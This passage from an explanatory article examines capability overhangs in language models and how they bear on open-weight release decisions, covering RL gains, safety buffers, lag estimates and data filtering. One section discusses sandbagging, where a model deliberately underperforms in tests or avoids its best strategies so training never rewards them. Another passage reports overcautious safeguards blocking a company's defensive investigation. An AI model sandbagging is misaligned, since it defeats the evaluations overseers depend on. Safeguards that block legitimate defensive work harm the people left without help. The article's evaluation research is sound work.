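One reply is that the RL runs were too short and too narrow. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training (ProRL) of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU-hours on five kinds of task. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, and whenever progress stalled, the researchers replaced the reference with a newer copy. Average single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains can't settle the dispute, because a model that went from solving a puzzle once in 50 attempts to solving it nearly every time would show the same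 rise.

Tasks that the original model always fails are more informative. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a family of programming puzzles that it never solved. Rewarding only programs that passed every test produced no improvement, because none ever did. Giving partial credit for each test passed allowed the model to improve. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs still passed every test, but by the end of training it solved nearly all the puzzles. Training therefore seems to have done more than make an existing solution more frequent, unless the original success rate was too low to observe.

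*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found smaller gains of the same kind in mathematics. During RL, the model began to solve some problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a growing number of others. The overall score at 256 attempts can therefore fall even though the model has learned something. Part of the gain may be luck, since Xu and colleagues saw an unchanged model solve some problems that it had failed in every earlier attempt. But when the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts, the score with 256 attempts rose above the original's on difficult tests, which luck doesn't easily explain.

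*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the original model could solve and the trained one cannot. Without this list, gains and losses can cancel out in the total score. The lost problems are often ones that repeated attempts would have solved.

The newest evidence can support either side. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through 13 checkpoints of RL on school word problems. Its single-attempt score rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its score with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They read this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The 94.5% suggests that it did for most of the problems. But the rise to 96.9% is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, and on its own it would be weak evidence that the model learned something new.

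Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question either. Bangera and Gupta trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning errors from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints, so RL had not improved the model's internal representation of mistakes. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were undetectable early in RL and clearly present by the end.

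#### Why both sides can be right

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting findings, based on models whose training data the researchers controlled. RL raised the score with 128 attempts only when the original training had covered the task lightly and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which original training covers heavily, while studies that found new abilities mostly used artificial tasks that it covers little.

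Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, turns this into a procedure to run before training. The tester has the model attempt complete problems many times, then tests it on each step of the solution separately. Together, the results suggest what RL will do.

| Situation | Complete solutions in many attempts | Separate steps | Expected effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | present | reliable | large gain with one attempt, little with many |
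| Composition-limited | rare or absent | reliable | gains with one attempt and with many, if training finds any complete solution to reward |
| Acquisition-limited | rare or absent | unreliable | little, until other training supplies the missing steps |

Qu tested the idea on three small language models, using artificial tasks that require combining simple operations. Some checkpoints performed every operation reliably but gained nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution during training. Adding a modest number of worked examples that combined the operations fixed this, and RL then brought large gains. When a model can perform each operation but can't yet combine them, a failed RL run is therefore a poor guide to what it could learn. The procedure needs a correct list of steps, which is easy to write for an artificial task but much harder for a research problem.

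### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Random rewards seemed to provide the most striking support for the view that RL reveals abilities a model already has. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the familiar set of 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from somewhere else.

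Some of the improvement probably came from this experiment's low baseline. The gain from random rewards would shrink to roughly 6 or 7 points if it were measured from the score that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the untrained model.

Leaked test problems are another explanation. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the 500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. Llama and OLMo models also gained little from random rewards or got worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a test newer than the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) then repeated the training on newly generated calculations that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the score, random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made the score collapse.

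*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for memorization inside the model and identified layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. Its evidence is partly circular, though, because it counted a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could have learned to solve some of those questions.

Other researchers look for an explanation in the training procedure. RL programs usually clip each update, which limits how far it can change the probability of a word. One theory is that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and argues that random rewards do less damage to strong models because these models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

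Mao and colleagues found that neither leakage nor answer quality fully explains the gains. Random rewards sometimes helped a lot even though the arithmetic problems were newly generated. They also trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of main training, and the other from early in mid-training, the next stage, which uses more carefully chosen data. When both were trained on answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one never finished above 9.5%. The average gains were much smaller, at 4.5 points for the later checkpoint and 0.6 for the earlier one.

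A further test replaced the questions with random text. A later mid-training checkpoint's score still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. This training can't have taught the model arithmetic, and may just have made it more consistent at writing out its working and answer.

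Mao and colleagues describe three stages in OLMo-2's training. Very early on, even correct rewards added only 0.4 points on average. By the end of the main training, the model still scored just 2.5% by default, but correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. At the start of mid-training, the third stage, random rewards added 26.8 points on average because scores rose sharply in four of eight runs. Their effect was erratic during this stage. The average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of twelve checkpoints, and at one checkpoint random rewards lowered the score by 11.8 points.

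A training run with random rewards is a useful control when measuring an overhang. If it raises scores as much as a run with correct rewards, the correct answers probably taught the model nothing. The gain still counts towards the overhang if it also appears on new problems, but a gain that appears only on old public problems may be only recall.

### An ability that ordinary prompts can't reach

OLMo's hidden readiness became visible only through more training, but researchers reached a hidden ability directly in small image models. For *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained models to draw simple shapes from a coded description of their properties. The training images included large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, the model had to treat size and colour as separate properties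 and combine them in a new way.

For part of its training, a model given the code for a small blue circle drew something closer to one of the kinds it had seen. During that period, the researchers could still get the right image by altering the model's internal representation. The ordinary code worked only later in training. The model therefore learned in two phases, first acquiring the ability and then coming to use it in response to its normal input.

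During the first phase, a tester who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability. Making such internal changes requires access to the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. But the images were tiny and had only a handful of properties, and the researchers knew exactly which property to adjust. Park and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to large models. Nobody has an equivalent list of internal adjustments for a task such as planning a laboratory procedure.

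### When failure is evidence of inability

Developers want to treat the result of an elicitation effort as an upper limit on a model's capability, so that if their best attempt failed, others would fail too. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the assumptions behind this inference. It distinguishes between using elicitation to anticipate what people will do with the model and using it to catch a model that underperforms in tests, whether deliberately (sandbagging) or through a habit acquired in training.

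#### Good demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning on people's work relies on people being able to demonstrate the approach that works best for the model. Redwood Research points out that models often work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to imitate the humans might have scored lower.

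The experiments with password-locked models confirmed that the source of the demonstrations matters, since those from a weak model left much of the hidden ability unrecovered. A null result is therefore stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if the tester tried demonstrations from several sources, including the model's own successful attempts.

The training tasks also have to resemble the test. If a developer has only ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, a model could hold back on one of the other five without training ever correcting it. The obvious remedy is to collect more tasks, but they are expensive to make.

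#### Adequate exploration

The corresponding assumption for RL is that the model sometimes succeeds. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, reached the same conclusion from a simplified version of the procedure.

Testers can easily mistake a low success rate for zero. If a model fails n independent attempts at a problem, its true success rate could be as high as about 3/n (the 95% upper limit), or 1.2% for 256 failures. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 256 about 77% of the time, yet an RL run with 100,000 attempts at the problem would probably produce around 100 successes.

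So testers should report the number of rewarded training attempts with any null result. If hundreds of attempts were rewarded and the score still didn't change, the failure is evidence about that method. If none were, the run didn't test whether the model could learn the task, and the tester should first try partial credit, easier versions of the problem or a few worked solutions. The puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* would have looked impossible to anyone who stopped after trying the all-or-nothing reward.

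A model might also avoid its best strategies on purpose, so that training never rewards them. In a post, Redwood Research suggested having a person name a promising strategy and check whether the model follows it. Redwood doubted that models at the time could underperform in such a targeted way, but developers would have to revisit that judgement as models improve.

#### Comparable effort by later users

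The third assumption is that the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research considers this fairly easy to judge while conditions stay fixed, because it only requires comparing the two groups' labour and skill. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model.

Open weights undermine the comparison because conditions change after release. The post concedes that no developer can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", whose published methods become available to the same lone terrorist. It proposes forecasting future improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. But repeating the tests protects the public only while the developer still controls the weights, so after an open release the developer has to depend on the forecast.

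#### Showing that the method could have worked

A null result is also more convincing if the same procedure works where the answer is known, such as when it recovers an ability that testers have hidden in a copy of the model. Redwood Research recommends testing several kinds of hidden ability, since deliberately hidden ones may be unusually easy to recover. This check can't cover an ability that no one has seen the model display.

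The near-zero gains in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests are reasonably credible by these standards, because the model could already solve some of the puzzles and a similar procedure had raised scores in biology. They are least informative about what later users could achieve, since those users may have better scaffolds and methods.

### Why the size of an overhang is hard to predict

Researchers disagree about whether overhangs are large and whether they are growing. Those who think they are growing point out that companies move on to the next model before anyone has fully explored the current one. People discovered much of what GPT-3 could do only after its release, and they will presumably know more tricks for today's models in three years than they do now.

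Sceptics reply that developers now do so much RL before release that they have already captured most of the easy gains. METR's small gains from improving its GPT-4 agent fit this view. Some sceptics accept that a model might match one six to twelve months newer if users spent very heavily on each answer, but say few would pay for it. The success of reasoning models supports both sides, because it showed that a large gain had been available from earlier models, but much of that gain is now part of the default score.

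Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the tasks studied. RL works best where a program can check the answer, so the overhang may have shrunk in mathematics and programming. It may remain large in work that is harder to score, such as running a small business or operating a computer through its screen, where hardly anyone has measured it.

The evidence also comes from few models. Most studies of fine-tuning and RL use Qwen, and most studies of how readiness develops use OLMo, because its developers published the checkpoints. Even within OLMo-2, the timing differed by task. At one point in the main training, RL with correct rewards brought the model to 97.5% on looking up invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic. Mao and colleagues saw a broadly similar order of stages in OLMo-3, but random rewards began to help later, and they never helped much in the smaller SmolLM2.

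No known law relates the size of an overhang to a model's scale or earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL reliably widens the range of problems a checkpoint can solve only when its training data and size have given it enough ability to build on, but the paper doesn't establish how much of each a model needs. The default score can be misleading. Qu cites work by Kang and colleagues in which models with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning sometimes scored lower after RL, while the score with many attempts and the loss on unseen examples were better predictors of the score after RL. Size alone doesn't predict the gain either, since OLMo-2 checkpoints with the same 7 billion parameters gained between 0.4 and 79.5 points from the same training.

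## Using the estimate in a decision to release weights

A developer deciding whether to publish weights must rely on a measured overhang that is probably too low. How much this matters depends on what the developer can still do after release.

A company that sells access to a closed model can judge the model together with the controls around it. Davidson and colleagues argue that such a company may need less margin for error at launch, because it can monitor use and respond if someone finds a dangerous enhancement. However, customers who can fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its safeguards, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

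A developer that publishes weights gives up these controls and has to consider what a capable user could get the model to do, with current or later methods. Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguish four groups of users: ordinary people who run what others have built, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain the whole model, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. A release reaches all four at once, and a professional team can publish a modified version that even the least skilled users can download. The developer therefore has to test what the strongest group could do with the model, even if it worries mainly about the least skilled users.

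### An invented example

Suppose a developer has two models and tests each on 200 tasks that stand in for the steps of a dangerous project. Specialists have judged that a model that can complete 50% of these tasks would give a novice serious help. The developer then spends two months and $500,000 trying to raise each score. All the numbers here are made up.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Default score | 40% | 40% |
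| Measured overhang | 14 points | 2 points |
| Best measured score | 54% | 42% |
| Danger threshold | 50% | 50% |

Both default scores are below the 50% threshold, so the developer might reasonably sell monitored access to either model. Releasing Model A's weights is harder to justify, because the developer has just shown that spending $500,000 can probably raise its score above the threshold. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a 54% score is about 3.5 points, which leaves roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true score is below the threshold. But the measured overhang is a lower bound, and some users will have bigger budgets or better ideas.

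Model B is the harder case. Its best measured score is 8 points below the threshold, so the developer has to estimate how likely it is that someone will eventually raise that score by another 8 points.

### Safety buffers and lower thresholds

Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer for this purpose. Protective measures begin at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous, which leaves room for later enhancements. As a rule for releasing weights, this becomes

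default score + measured overhang + buffer < danger threshold

Model B passes with a buffer of 7 points and fails with a buffer of 9. A developer that skips elicitation needs a buffer that also covers the overhang elicitation would have measured, without knowing its size. Davidson and colleagues recommend using the best available enhancements in the evaluation, so that the buffer only has to cover later ones.

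A buffer can also be built into the pass mark. A rule that Anthropic published in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a danger threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, 22 independent attempts will include at least one success about 90% of the time. The rule therefore allowed generously for users who can retry and recognise a success, but not for tasks that a model never solves by default and could learn to solve with more training. Reinforcement learning has taught at least one small model to solve puzzles it had always failed.

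Concordia AI and Z.AI similarly argue that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and run it without being monitored. They combine four considerations: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced group could get out of it, and how well society could absorb the harm. The last can raise a threshold as well as lower it. For example, a given level of biological skill would be less dangerous if companies that make DNA to order screened every request.

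The framework gives no figure for how much lower the thresholds should be, and it relies on an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each consideration, so two developers could apply it carefully to Model B and reach opposite decisions.

### How large a buffer should be

The size of a buffer depends on how much further gain the developer expects, how unsure it is of that estimate, and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the developer of Model B expects later methods to add 3 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points to cover error in both the forecast and the measured score. If the possible gains are normally distributed, the chance that someone eventually takes the model past the threshold is about 16%.

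Let b be the benefit of releasing the model, H the harm if it crosses the threshold, and p the chance that it does. Release is worthwhile if p × H is less than b. If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, the developer should accept at most a 5% chance, which requires

buffer = μ + 1.64σ = 3 + 1.64 × 5 ≈ 11 points

where μ is the expected further gain and σ is its standard deviation. Model B has only 8 points to spare, so the developer should keep the weights private. But if a longer test and a better forecast cut the standard deviation to 2.5 points, the necessary buffer falls to about 7 points and the chance of crossing to about 2%. The developer could then publish the same model with the same score. Better elicitation research can therefore justify a release as well as prevent one.

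The normal curve is the weakest part of this calculation. The same training improved OLMo-2's checkpoints by such different amounts that a buffer covering the largest gain would rule out nearly every useful model. Davidson and colleagues write that a better estimate would require knowing how quickly returns diminish as people combine enhancements, whether the total gain has a ceiling, and how fast the best enhancements improve over time. They also note that larger models often benefit more, so a buffer that suited last year's model may be too small for this year's.

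Two checks would narrow the range. One is to record how the best score grows with the elicitation budget. If going from $50,000 to $500,000 added one point, the next tenfold increase probably won't add ten, at least with known methods. If it added six, the score is still rising and the measured overhang is a poor guide to the maximum. The other check is to apply today's methods to a model that the developer tested two years ago. The increase over the best score from that time is an example of what a buffer has to cover, although developers may now capture more of the easy gains before release.

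If a developer knows too little about the overhang to do more than guess at a buffer, it can postpone the decision and offer limited access while it learns more, rather than hide the uncertainty behind a precise number.

### What developers do in practice

Few developers publish the evidence that this reasoning requires. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research institute RAND, proposes evaluation approaches designed for the particular risks of open weights. It reviews 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most satisfied none.

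Companies' written policies also cover later enhancements poorly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a policy explains how post-training enhancements affect its capability assessments. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on it, at 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Microsoft earned its score by promising to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. For an open model, re-evaluation after release can only inform the next release and warn the people who might have to deal with the consequences.

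Two other scores are relevant to safety buffers. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on stating their danger thresholds in numbers, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. Without a numerical threshold, a company has nothing to subtract a buffer from. Ten scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as the falling cost of elicitation. Stelling and colleagues scored what the policies promised in late 2025, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

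NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, has recommended standardising audits and tests of powerful open-weight models, and making them compulsory where appropriate, to give policymakers evidence.

### Marginal and absolute risk

A danger threshold concerns absolute risk, which is how much harm people could do with the model. An alternative is marginal risk, which is only the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk.

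The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is strong when an equally capable model is already available to download. Withholding a second one denies its benefits to legitimate users and does little to hinder people who would misuse it. Concordia AI and Z.AI use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. They ask for the most intensive evaluation if an open model would exceed the best closed ones, standard evaluation if it would match them, and lighter checks if it is well behind.

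The release decision can depend on which models the new one is compared with. An open model that matches a closed one in capability still adds risk if the closed model refuses dangerous requests and its owner bans misusers, because the open release has no such controls. Comparing the new model with other open models avoids this problem, provided the tester puts as much effort into improving them as into improving the new model. OpenAI did not put in equal effort when it tested gpt-oss-120b.

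A marginal test can also miss a large increase that happens in small steps. Suppose developers may release any open model that scores no more than 5 points above the best one already available. If the best open model scores 38% on a test with a danger threshold of 50%, and each new release adds 3 points, every release passes the marginal test, even though the fifth scores 53%. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned of this pattern in 2025, and Concordia AI and Z.AI now advise developers to review periodically whether the accumulated increase calls for a different threshold.

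Competition can have a similar effect on safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that allowed each company to consider its competitors' practices when deciding whether its own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, its own release would add little risk. If every company reasons this way, standards can fall without any of them intending it, even though the reasoning may be correct in each case.

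A release decision needs both absolute risk, which shows whether the modified model would be dangerous, and marginal risk, which shows whether withholding it would make much difference. Evaluators can keep the baseline from drifting by comparing each new model with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with recent releases.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models matters to both measures and gives defenders time to prepare before a capability becomes available without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the lag for cybersecurity in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten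 months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated company network where an agent must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. In that simulation, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

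AISI did not fine-tune the open models for these tests or make any specific effort at elicitation or optimisation, and it says it probably underestimated their maximum capability slightly. The size of the underestimate is hard to check without doing that extra work. OpenAI's near-zero gains from security training suggest it is small, but the improvement METR got from a little work on o1's scaffold suggests it may be larger. If someone could raise GLM-5.2's score by as much as two months of progress at the frontier, the shorter lag would fall from four months to two.

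At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 71 runs with the open DeepSeek model would cost as much as one with the closed Opus model. On tasks where retrying helps, comparing the models at equal cost would therefore favour the open model more than AISI's comparison at equal numbers of attempts.

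Other measurements broadly agree. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, citing external data. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also describes open models as getting closer to the best closed ones. Neither the figure nor the trend measures what open models could do after fine-tuning.

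A lag in months can stay the same while the difference in capability grows. In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large jumps from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results did not predict when open models would match them. AISI and its American counterpart later jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive security tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

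### Filtering the training data

A developer could also try to limit how much hazardous capability users can draw out of the model. The main method is to remove hazardous text from the data before training, so that a user would have to teach the model the subject from scratch.

The best-known evidence is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered text related to biological threats out of a model's original training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that this and similar work greatly reduced models' knowledge of such topics, and that the filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. Concordia AI and Z.AI add that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers try to make safe after training, with no loss on unrelated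 tasks.

Filtering doesn't always work. It made little apparent difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, though OpenAI's comparison with another model was weak evidence either way. Casper and colleagues suggest that results depend on the details of the filter, which developers seldom publish. In the studies they review, removing whole areas of science gave lasting protection, while removing a narrow topic or trying to prevent a simple tendency such as rudeness did not. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against offensive text.

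A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. This is a serious gap because search tools are now standard, and browsing was one of the two main causes of the biology gains in OpenAI's worst-case test. Filtering may therefore lower a model's score much more when it works alone than when it has a library of documents, so a tester should measure both scores.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also discarded many harmless documents. In biology, a developer may accept some loss of useful knowledge. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders rely on the same understanding of software flaws, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. Bengio and colleagues also note a commercial obstacle, since customers value strong programming skills. Filtering seems most useful as one way to reduce the overhang in biology, and developers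 still need to measure what is left.

### The cost of withholding a model

With a larger buffer, developers withhold more harmless models from the public. In the invented example, the developer withheld Model B, which had a 16% chance of crossing the threshold, so there was an 84% chance that nobody would ever have made it dangerous. Withholding it can still be the right decision if the possible harm is great enough, but the developer should weigh the lost benefits against that harm.

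Defence is one such benefit. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A defender who holds the weights can also adapt a model to a particular network and use it without sending confidential data to another company.

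More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a similar case in a letter that month. They acknowledged that open weights carry real risks but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have commercial interests, since NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Which side is right probably depends on the field, because a software company can repair a flaw within days of a model finding it, while a society needs much longer to prepare for a new pathogen.

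Releasing weights also benefits research. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found that among the studies it reviewed that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals, most needed the weights. Researchers did almost nothing with closed models except prompt them and read the answers. If developers withheld every model whose overhang was uncertain, outside researchers would have fewer ways to reduce that uncertainty.

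Developers also have options between full release and no release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into three zones. A model in the green zone can be fully released only if the risk stays acceptable after others have modified it. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it gradually, for example by limiting it to vetted researchers or a hosted service. The developer suspends the release of a model in the red zone. Model B would fit the yellow zone while its developer tried to narrow the forecast.

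Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then the company offered wider access and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Because the weights are public, Z.AI can no longer restrict the model in response. The finding doesn't show that Z.AI's evaluations missed the ability, or that publishing the weights was a mistake, since defenders can use the same skill to find out which fixes are most urgent.
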